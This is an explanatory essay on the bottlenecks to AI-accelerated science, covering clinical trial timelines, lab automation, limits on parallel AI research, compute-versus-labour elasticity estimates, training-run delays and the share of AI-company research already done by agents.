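Osteoporosis is Teslo's main example. Experiments on rats predict unusually well which osteoporosis drugs will work, and 83.7 percent of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 57.8 percent across all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development. Because fractures are rare and unpredictable, a Phase 3 trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 participants and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

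Both sides are partly right. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a trial of a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. At the same rate of recruitment, 16 months of recruiting would become four. A larger effect does not shorten the time needed to see an outcome in each patient in the same way. The COVID vaccine trials were a favourable case because infections were so common that the benefit showed within months.

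Safety testing also requires large trials. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand, a company has to treat about 3,000 people, however well the drug works. If the side effect takes five years to appear, it also has to wait five years.

But a higher success rate can shorten the search for a treatment even if no single trial gets faster. Raising the share of candidates that succeed from 10 percent to 50 percent would cut the average number of attempts needed to find a working drug from ten to two. If each attempt depends on the results of the last, this would save far more time than halving the length of each trial.

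Amodei has since put more emphasis on regulation. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he predicted that AI will discover drugs so quickly that the approval process won't be able to keep up. In the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he puts the typical time in the regulatory process at seven to eight years and proposes reforms. This brings him closer to Teslo's position that better drugs alone won't be enough, although Teslo puts more weight on running early trials faster and Amodei on requiring less testing.

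### Ways to shorten trials

The most direct way to avoid a long wait is to measure something that changes sooner. Clinical trials can do this with a surrogate endpoint, an early marker that reliably predicts whether patients will benefit. For example, bone density can stand in for fractures. Such markers already influence which drugs companies develop. According to a 2015 study cited by Teslo, about 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers relied on short-term markers, compared with about half for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research investment.

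Proving that a marker works can be slow, because researchers have to compare it with the outcome it is meant to predict. Getting bone density accepted for osteoporosis trials took 12 years. Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and an opaque approval process more than the science. AI could therefore help by combining data from old trials, if companies shared it. Few trials have run long enough to provide such data for ageing. In Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* (2026), Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, says there is no practical way to measure the lifespans of large numbers of primates.

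Choosing better candidates has produced the clearest results so far. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75 percent of AI-enabled drugs from small, newer companies succeeded in Phase 1 over the latest three years, a substantially higher share than for comparable drugs developed without AI. In Phase 2, AI-enabled drugs did about as well as the others, and too few have reached Phase 3 to compare. An earlier analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues, which Dubach summarises, also found that AI-discovered molecules did better in Phase 1, succeeding 80 to 90 percent of the time compared with a historical 40 to 65 percent. In Phase 2 they succeeded about 40 percent of the time, which is no better than usual.

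Phase 1 mainly tests safety, so AI seems to help design drugs that the body tolerates, but it has not yet been shown to predict which ones will cure people. Raising Phase 1 success from 52 to 75 percent, with the later phases unchanged, would still increase the overall success rate from 10 to about 14 percent. However, the samples are small, and companies that use AI may differ from others in ways that also affect success.

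The best-known single case is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for a lung-scarring disease. Francis describes it as the first drug discovered and designed entirely by generative AI to show signs of working in a randomised trial. It still needs larger trials. According to Transformer, no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market by August 2026. Drug development took longer in 2025 than in 2024, so AI has not made it faster overall.

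Adaptive trials save time by letting researchers change the trial as results come in. They can drop a dose that isn't working, stop early if the benefit is overwhelming, or go straight from Phase 2 to Phase 3 within one study. Removing a 21.6-month gap from a ten-year process would make it 1.2 times as fast. AI could help by analysing results as they arrive, but companies need to agree on the rules with regulators before the trial starts.

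Simulation could save the most time, because it might replace slow experiments altogether. In a 2026 essay, Amodei suggests using AI to predict whether a drug is toxic, to choose doses, and to create synthetic control arms, which replace some untreated patients with predictions or existing records. If half of a trial's patients are in the control group, replacing all of them would halve the number of patients to recruit, but it would also remove the protection against bias from random assignment.

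Biologists cannot yet simulate even simple organisms reliably. McCarty notes that nobody can be sure whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli* without trying it. AlphaFold succeeded partly because it learned from a large, clean database of protein shapes that scientists had already measured. Transformer points out that no such database exists for cancer, and that measuring a cell's contents kills the cell, so researchers cannot watch the same cell change. Teslo adds that better models need data from human trials, which arrive only as fast as the trials run.

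One reader's reply to Teslo, published by Asimov Press, is that AI as capable as the best researchers would need no more data than they do. Such AI might also invent faster tests, such as tests on lab-grown organs made from a patient's own cells, that give results 100 times sooner than trials and predict the trials' outcomes with 99 percent certainty. Researchers could then make most of their mistakes in the fast tests and run only one slow trial at the end.

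Someone would first have to show that the test is that reliable. Doing so with reasonable confidence would take about 30 correct predictions in a row, because a test that is right only 90 percent of the time would still have a 4 percent chance of getting them all right. The 30 trials could run at the same time, so the delay would be the length of one trial. Until then, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues, a prediction is not evidence that a drug helps patients, and the FDA should reward AI that produces better evidence instead of letting AI replace it.

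### Automated laboratories and work by hand

Automated laboratories can work at night and run many experiments at once. A robot that never stops works 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a technician. This increases output and shortens any experiment that would otherwise wait for someone to come back to work, but it does not make cells divide faster. If half of an experiment's time is cell growth and half is handling, robots that do the handling ten times faster make the whole experiment about 1.8 times as fast.

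One commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of Amodei's essay, is more optimistic. The commenter argues that humanlike robots could speed up real-world experiments at least tenfold, and that nanotechnology might remove the limit on experiments. That is plausible for experiments limited by manual work, but much less plausible for a mouse study that takes months because mice age slowly.

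Robots also have trouble handling experiments. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. To find such a problem, a robot would have to notice an oily film that nobody had told it to look for. Kimmel told Transformer that industrial robots are good at repeating fixed movements, while biology requires many small decisions based on faint signals.

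AI can direct people instead of robots, and Amodei imagines it telling human assistants which experiments to run. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI advice helps beginners do laboratory work. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of tasks, including growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025.

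AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times.

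In the trial, the models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to do something by hand. Current models are considerably better, and trained scientists might gain more or less than beginners, so the trial is a poor guide to what AI can do for a professional laboratory today.

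AI did save time in growing cells. Participants with AI succeeded about six days sooner than those without it and needed fewer attempts. Their cells presumably grew no faster, but they had fewer failed cultures, each of which adds days of waiting.

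## How much research can be done in parallel

Even if an experiment takes a fixed time, a laboratory can run more of them at once, and fully automated research would supply huge numbers of AI researchers to do so. But there may be a limit to how many AI researchers can do useful work at the same time. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the standard growth models leave out this limit.

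A manufacturer who doubles every input can at least double output by repeating the same process. But two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery between them, because a second copy of a blueprint adds nothing to the first. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

### A ceiling on useful effort

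The exponent λ lowers the return to each extra researcher but puts no upper limit on the rate of progress, so enough researchers can make it arbitrarily high.

Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory whose engineers are trying to make robots faster or more cheaply. Suppose they would need a year to double the factory's productivity. If λ is 0.5, the idea production function implies that 2.8 billion times as many engineers could do it in ten minutes. In reality, no number of engineers could, because they have to identify improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once, and better robots might rebuild the factory faster. But at any given moment, the existing tools limit how many engineers can do useful work.

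Trammell therefore adds another input, "parallelization technology", which covers everything that helps researchers divide, coordinate and combine their work. One example is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents. If R is the research effort available and P is the most that this technology can absorb, then:

useful research effort = min(R, P)

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the ceiling, P, is a thousand times today's research effort. A hundredfold increase in researchers would make progress ten times as fast, with or without the ceiling. A millionfold increase would make progress a thousand times as fast without the ceiling, but only about 32 times as fast with it.

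Data from below the ceiling therefore provide no evidence of where it is. Trammell thinks almost all historical data come from below the ceiling, because parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers limited research more than the ceiling did. In AI, for example, recurrent neural networks, once the standard language models, had to process a training text one word at a time. Transformers, which replaced them, process all the words at once during training, so developers can train the same model on far more chips.

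Research effort may now grow much faster than in the past. Cunningham and colleagues note that in July 2026 OpenAI reported a hundredfold increase over six months in the share of its research computing used by AI coding agents. They estimate the returns to research from the historical growth of AI software and of research effort, but warn that this method works only while progress is steady. They do not expect progress to stay steady if AI starts to speed up its own development.

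This weakens the case for an explosion more than the case against it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from empirical evidence that the feedback from automated AI research could overcome diminishing returns. If software has improved faster than research effort has grown (r above one), the standard model predicts an explosion, but in Trammell's model the outcome also depends on P. If r is below one, both models rule out an explosion with fixed chips.

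### Three ways the ceiling can move

The benchmark in which AI does all research on a fixed stock of chips shows how P matters. There, research effort R doubles whenever the efficiency of AI software, A, doubles. Let P grow φ times as fast as A. Once P is smaller than R, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(φλ − β), so it keeps rising only if φλ is greater than β. An explosion then has two requirements:

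r > 1 and φ > 1/r

The second says that the ceiling must rise faster than the research effort needed to keep growth steady as ideas get harder to find.

Trammell distinguishes three cases. If P grows at least as fast as research effort (φ ≥ 1), the standard result survives. If P grows more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens but takes longer. This case corresponds to a φ between 1/r and 1, if one measures the frontier by the effort needed to advance it at a steady rate. If P grows only fast enough to sustain exponential growth (φ = 1/r), automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

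The table illustrates these cases with an r of 2 (λ = 1 and β = 0.5), so the dividing line is a φ of 0.5. It assumes that P equals R at the start and that the first doubling of software efficiency takes a year. The last row adds a case where the ceiling rises too slowly even for exponential growth.

| φ | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
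|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 29% shorter | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 0.75 | 16% shorter | 5.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 0.5 | The same | 10 years | Never |
| 0.25 | 19% longer | 25 years | Never |

In practice P may start far above R, and then even the third case allows a lot of acceleration. If φ is 0.5 and P starts at a hundred times R, growth speeds up until software is 10,000 times more efficient. By then a doubling takes less than four days instead of a year, and it stays that short. Other limits would probably constrain growth long before that point. Whether the limit on parallel work is a serious bottleneck therefore depends on both how high the ceiling is when AI takes over research and how fast it rises afterwards.

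Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises the argument as showing that these constraints could delay or even prevent a technological singularity. Trammell concludes more cautiously that they will not necessarily do either, and that automating research will still probably produce an explosion.

The two requirements resemble those Tadepalli derives for the case where humans do a shrinking share of tasks. But the ceiling in Tadepalli's model disappears once AI can do every task, whereas Trammell's remains.

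Trammell's ceiling applies to research, not production. If robots could do all physical work, twice as many robots with twice the materials, energy and land could build twice as many new robots. The robot population could therefore grow exponentially as long as those inputs lasted, even if technology did not improve.

### Steps that have to wait for earlier steps

AI research has a ceiling partly because of what Trammell calls serial depth. Training adjusts a model in a long series of steps, each starting from the result of the one before. More chips let a company run more experiments in parallel, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten a given sequence of steps.

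A company also can't avoid the wait by trying everything at once. Trammell considers a model with 10 trillion parameters, each either zero or one, which has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions. With today's technology, a device that stored them all would have to be far bigger than the observable universe. Researchers can run only a tiny fraction of the possible experiments, and they choose better if they can learn from earlier results.

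Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates how much this waiting matters when research is otherwise very fast. The model uses the ratio of how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity to how much harder further progress becomes. If the ratio is above one, improvements reinforce themselves. More research effort speeds this up, but each development cycle can multiply a small extra gain in capability by at most the ratio. With a ratio of 2 and a six-month cycle, the extra gain doubles every six months at best, however many researchers there are. With a three-month cycle, it could double every three months. Burtsev adds that coordination and other constraints on parallel work may limit growth before the cycle length does.

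Smarter AI researchers could partly overcome this ceiling. A researcher who chooses better experiments needs fewer rounds to reach the same result, and Trammell notes that each copy of an AI system may improve its judgement much faster than people can. The ceiling limits what a company gains from running more copies, so it matters less if most progress comes from better copies.

### Coordination among AI researchers

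A million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and spread out across promising directions. In some ways this should be easier for them than for people. A new employee may need years of education and months to learn how a project works, while a new copy of an AI system can start with the same weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and information as an experienced one. Copies can also share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell expects that replacing human researchers with AI could therefore bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together productively.

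Better memory and the ability to keep learning after training might raise the limit further. If AI researchers could also exchange their internal states directly instead of writing messages, coordination might stop being the main constraint. The need to run some experiments one after another would then matter more.

But copies with the same weights tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, and considers the lack of diversity among today's AI systems a severe limitation.

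A standard formula from statistics shows how such similarity can create a ceiling. Suppose n AI researchers estimate how well a new training method will work, and the company averages their answers. If the correlation between any two researchers' errors is ρ, the average is as accurate as one from this many independent researchers:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If AI researchers' errors of judgement have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand of them are about as accurate as ten independent researchers, and a million are hardly any better. With a correlation of 0.5, any number of them are at most as accurate as two independent researchers. Even if they all think alike, they can still divide up routine work that doesn't depend on judgement, such as testing a thousand different settings.

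Developers may be able to lower the correlation. Trammell points out that neural networks are much easier to change than human brains, so a company could train copies differently or let them learn from different experiences. AI teams might then become more diverse than human teams of the same size. However, copies that know different things lose part of the advantage of starting out identical.

Shared weights and logs also don't prevent duplication between rival companies, which keep their results secret. Trammell mentions one advantage of AI researchers, that they presumably won't leave a company to found a competitor. Burtsev's model shows how much sharing between companies could matter. Suppose two companies each have a ratio of only 0.7, so improvements fade within each. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements, the combined ratio is 1.1, and improvements reinforce themselves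 across the industry.

### Measuring what extra agents add

Trammell wrote in July 2026 that researchers had barely studied how much AI research can happen in parallel, and proposed an experiment. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient. At some group size, additional agents would mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how much the tools raise that limit, which determines whether it can keep up with the number of agents.

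Progress also slows down because the easiest improvements come first. One way to separate the two effects is to compare a hundred agents working for a day with one agent working for a hundred days. Both do the same amount of work on the same problem, so if the single agent gets further, the difference is due to working in parallel. If the hundred agents only get as far as one agent does in ten days, λ is 0.5. If a thousand agents get no further in a day than a hundred, the group has reached the ceiling.

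Even then, the agents may have run out of improvements they can find. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent optimising an algorithm to a robot that picks every apple up to a certain height. The robot may find apples that people have missed, but it can't reach the higher ones. *Does AI speed up research?*, which summarises the model, reports that in March 2026 agents seemed able to find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional work. More agents of the same ability would pick the low apples sooner but wouldn't reach any higher. An experiment on coordination would therefore need a problem on which a single agent, given enough time, keeps making progress.

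*GitSwarm* (2026) describes a system in which many AI agents store their code and results in a shared repository, so that later agents can build on earlier work. The agents worked for hours on three research tasks that required running experiments and sharing chips. In one task, on a type of language model called a looped transformer, results improved over the recorded runs. *GitSwarm* acknowledges that this doesn't show how much the agents gained from each other's discoveries. Running the same agents for the same time without access to each other's work would measure this more directly.

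Past research is also evidence of how much work can be done in parallel. Different teams could have found two improvements at the same time if each works without the other. If one is useful only in combination with the other, they probably had to come in sequence. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train the model as quickly as possible, has a detailed history of its records. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has sorted these records by how deep each idea was and where it came from, and marked those submitted by AI agents (METR, 2026).

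The records appear to include both improvements that could have been made in parallel and improvements that depended on earlier ones. The third record introduced a new training method called Muon, and the seventh came from upgrading a software library. Two teams could presumably have made these changes at the same time. The eighteenth lowered a cap on the model's output values from 30 to 15, which no one could try until the cap existed.

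## Computing power for experiments in AI research

To set each NanoGPT record, someone had to change the code, train the model again and time the training. One run takes little computing power because NanoGPT is small, but the same kind of test on a leading model takes far more chips. Experiments in AI research therefore take resources as well as thought, even though they don't involve mice or patients.

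A typical experiment compares a model trained with a proposed change to one trained without it. Researchers also run experiments to find the best settings or to check whether two improvements still help when combined. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing power for such experiments and 10 percent for the final training runs of its models.

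### Why AI researchers could run short of work

AI could supply far more researchers than any company has the chips to run experiments for. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million expert researchers if AI of that quality cost no more to run than today's systems.

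If a company went from 3,000 researchers to 3 million by adding AI researchers, without buying more chips for experiments, each researcher would have about a thousandth as much computing power to experiment with. Someone who used to start an experiment every day could then start one about every three years, or run one a thousandth of the size every day. The AI researchers also run on chips, so adding more of them may leave even fewer for experiments.

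Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work, and that computing power is useless without researchers to think of experiments worth running. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. The formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and experimental compute is one, so a thousandfold increase in labour with compute held fixed would make progress about 45 times as fast. If σ were zero and the company already had as many researchers as its chips could serve, the same increase would not speed up progress at all.

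### Estimating σ from prices

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, is the first attempt to estimate this σ from data. It uses 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

The method relies on how companies respond to prices. Computing became much cheaper over the decade while researchers' pay rose. A company that can easily replace researchers with computing should respond by using much more computing per employee. If a company keeps its costs as low as possible, the relationship is:

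compute per employee = constant × (wage / price of compute)^σ

If the price of computing halves relative to pay, a company with a σ of 2 uses four times as much computing per employee. With a σ of 1 it uses twice as much, and with a σ of zero the amount doesn't change. Fitting this equation to the data gives a σ of 2.58, which makes computing and researchers strong substitutes.

The second version of the equation counts experiments instead of raw computing power. It assumes that experiments have to grow along with the company's largest models, because a result from a small model may not hold for a big one. The number of experiments a company can run is then its research compute divided by the compute that its main training runs use:

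experiments per employee = constant × (wage / price of one experiment)^σ

This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers and experiments work only in fixed proportions.

A simplified example shows how the same facts can support both answers. Suppose a company's staff and pay stay the same while the price of computing falls to a tenth, and the company ends up using a hundred times as much computing for research. Measured by the amount of computing, a tenfold fall in price led to a hundredfold rise in use, so σ is 2. Now suppose that the company's largest model also takes a hundred times as much computing to train, and that experiments have to grow in proportion. The company then runs as many experiments as before, and each costs ten times as much. Measured by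 the number of experiments, a tenfold rise in price led to no change in use, so σ is zero.

### What follows for an explosion

Whitfill and Wu work out what each answer implies if AI can do all the cognitive labour and the stock of chips is fixed. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires r to exceed 1, the same threshold as in the benchmark without a bottleneck. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1 divided by the weight of labour in research effort, or about 1.8 at Greenblatt's weight of 0.55.

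If σ is below one, fixed experimental compute limits research effort, no matter how much labor is added. Growth can then explode only if β is negative, meaning that each advance makes the next one easier to find. But a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Even if σ, the elasticity of substitution between cognitive labour and computing power, is just below one, adding labour could still increase research effort greatly. If cognitive labour makes up 30 percent of an AI company's research budget and σ is 0.89, unlimited labour could raise research effort nearly 20-fold. If σ is near zero, unlimited labour could hardly raise research effort at all.

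### What the data cannot settle

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with parts of the data and with different methods:

| Data or method | σ if compute is the input | σ if experiments grow with the largest models |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
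| Local wages used to correct for two-way causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They call the results of these checks qualitatively similar. That is a fair description of the last column, but in the other column, calculating prices differently is enough to bring σ below one. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to rule out a value below one.

The weakest data concern research compute, which companies keep secret. Whitfill and Wu took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. You's estimate implies that OpenAI used nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs. The level of the ratio doesn't affect the two estimates of σ as long as it stays constant, but if it changed over the decade, both could be wrong.

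The assumption weakens the second version more. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of experiments a company can run never changes. The estimate then depends entirely on changes in staff numbers, and the staff figures include people who do no research.

It is unclear which version is right. If the first were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed its σ, but doing so lowered σ from 2.58 to about zero. However, the first version relies on better data. Wages, chip prices and the size of training runs moved together for most of the decade, so their effects are hard to separate with 27 observations. No company in the data had close to a thousand times the usual number of researchers per chip, which is the situation that matters for an explosion.

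Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest randomly varying how much labour and experimental compute research teams get, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If σ is near zero, doubling only one would help little, but doubling both would help a lot.

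### Getting more out of each experiment

Researchers rarely test a new idea at full size. They train several small models, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict how a large model would perform. If runs that use a thousandth of the largest run's computing power predict well enough, a company can do a thousand experiments with the computing power it would need for one at full size.

Running smaller experiments does not by itself remove the limit. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a company that only ever needs runs a thousandth of full size can run more experiments, but still a fixed number. The limit recedes only if the necessary size keeps shrinking, for example because AI researchers find better ways to extrapolate. Chan and colleagues consider such improvements plausible, but note that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales.

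More labour can also improve the choice and design of experiments, and Chan and colleagues report that AI systems sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. If one experiment in twenty leads to an improvement, choosing perfectly can make a laboratory at most twenty times as productive, unless the ideas themselves also get better.

Progress in software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A company that still learned what it needed from models of that quality could run 700 times as many experiments on the same chips. But if the models used in experiments have to keep up with the best models, the gain disappears, because more efficient training also improves the best models.

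Some improvements, such as code that makes better use of a chip, need no large training runs, but there tends to be a low limit on how much they can help. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that runs at 50 percent efficiency, which can at most become twice as fast.

### Improvements that appear only at scale

Even after someone has found a new algorithm, large training runs may be necessary to benefit from it. Cunningham and colleagues cite Hans Gundlach and others (2025), who found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest. Over five years, that compounds to about an eightfold gain for small models and nearly a hundredfold gain for the largest. The transformer, for example, brings large gains in large training runs but relatively small gains in small ones.

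Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. With training compute at 100, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising algorithm quality further, to 1,000, has no effect until the company gets more chips. In this case, explosive growth on a fixed number of chips would stall even if AI researchers kept finding better algorithms.

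Cunningham and colleagues also reply that companies may have developed algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have ever more chips. Unlike university laboratories, these companies had little reason to look for methods that make better use of a fixed amount of computing. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to look for them. Nobody knows how many such methods exist, so the history of AI cannot rule out either possibility.

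The dependence on scale also affects estimates of r, because a method can look better simply because training runs grew after its discovery. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the new model with the old methods would have taken 10^26 operations, so the new methods seem about 3.3 times as efficient. In a run of the 2025 size, they would have been only 2.5 times as efficient as the old ones.

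That correction lowers the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter, enough to reduce r from 1.2 to 0.9. Davidson expects the real correction to be small, because AI companies probably compare their methods every few months, and training runs grow less in a few months than in a year. The companies have not published the data needed to check this.

Fast progress in AI has always coincided with fast growth in computing power. Josh You finds in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has tripled every year. Chan and colleagues warn that estimates of r may therefore credit software with gains that depended on more chips, and that r would be lower if the number of chips stopped growing.

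The same problem arises in explaining recent progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Accounting for this extra computing power reduces AI's share to less than half. Tadepalli infers the increase in computing power from the incentive, so the lower estimate depends on that inference being correct.

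### Anthropic's figures on training compute

Evidence from Anthropic complicates both sides of the argument. In December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. He also wrote that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of the computation used had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. The largest models may have used more, since the figure applies only to most of the models.

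This is evidence against the idea that better models always need much larger training runs. It also casts doubt on the assumption behind Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate. If a company's computing power grows quickly while its main training runs do not, it can run more full-size experiments every year.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, nevertheless stressed on the same day that compute remains an important foundation of AI research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The two statements are compatible because a final training run uses only a small part of a company's computing power. At two dollars an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, or 1.4 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. Much of the rest presumably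 serves customers, but a large part could go to the experiments that produced the better algorithms. Kaplan's account therefore doesn't show that rapid progress is possible without rapidly growing computing power, only that it is possible without very large training runs.

Separating the two would require figures on how companies divide their chips among experiments, training and running AI researchers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measurements the company wants to make public.

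### The delay from training runs

Even a company with enough chips for every experiment has to wait for its models to train. Chan and colleagues report that the longest runs take three months or more, but they found no direct evidence of how much this wait would limit explosive growth.

A simple calculation suggests that training time would slow the acceleration without stopping it. The calculation uses the earlier example, in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, experiments are not a bottleneck, r is 2, and software efficiency takes a year to double for the first time. It adds the assumption that each new model takes three months to train, uses only the methods known when training began, and starts doing research when training ends. The table shows how many times more efficient software becomes in each year.

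| Year | No delay | Three-month training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 times | 1.8 times |
| 2 | 2.9 times | 2.0 times |
| 3 | 12 times | 2.7 times |
| 4 | Infinite after five months | 4.7 times |
| 5 | – | 18 times |

Ten doublings take five years instead of 3.3, or a little over six with six-month runs. Growth can no longer become infinite, but it still speeds up every year under the same condition, an r above 1. The difference between the two columns would matter a great deal to people trying to keep up with the technology.

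The delay could be shorter than three months, because a company can partly choose how long a run lasts. If training became ten times as efficient, the company could cut a three-month run to one month and still give the new model the equivalent of 3.3 times as much training, as long as the more efficient method needs fewer steps or quicker ones. Software that lets existing models run on fewer chips saves even more time, since the company can immediately use the freed chips to run more AI researchers.

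Companies can also keep improving a model they already have. Pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, teaches a model to predict text. A later stage, reinforcement learning, rewards it for completing tasks well. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning also takes chips and time, but a company does not have to repeat pretraining for every improvement.

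## Choosing, judging and reviewing: the steps of AI research that people still do

Chips limit how many experiments an AI company can run, but someone also has to choose the experiments, write the code, interpret the results and decide which ideas go into the next model. AI agents now write much of the code and run many of the experiments, while people still make most of the decisions and check the agents' work.

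### Carrying out experiments

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November it published a second *Research acceleration* report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*.

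In October, agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. A task counted as completed only if the agent finished it without anyone stepping in. Some of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, since the mix of tasks also changed.

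Agents' success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*).

OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents, though the question was hypothetical. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this implies that agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive.

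Anthropic instead measures the share of its research that its model Claude leads. It sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal work records and messages in July 2026 and sorted them into 378 detailed categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). One copy of Claude then investigated how people and AI do each kind of task, and another rated the level of automation.

By August, Claude led about 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" a task means completing most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. The index weights tasks by the human working time they take. Claude also produced the ratings, and it is not an ideal rater of its own developer's use of it.

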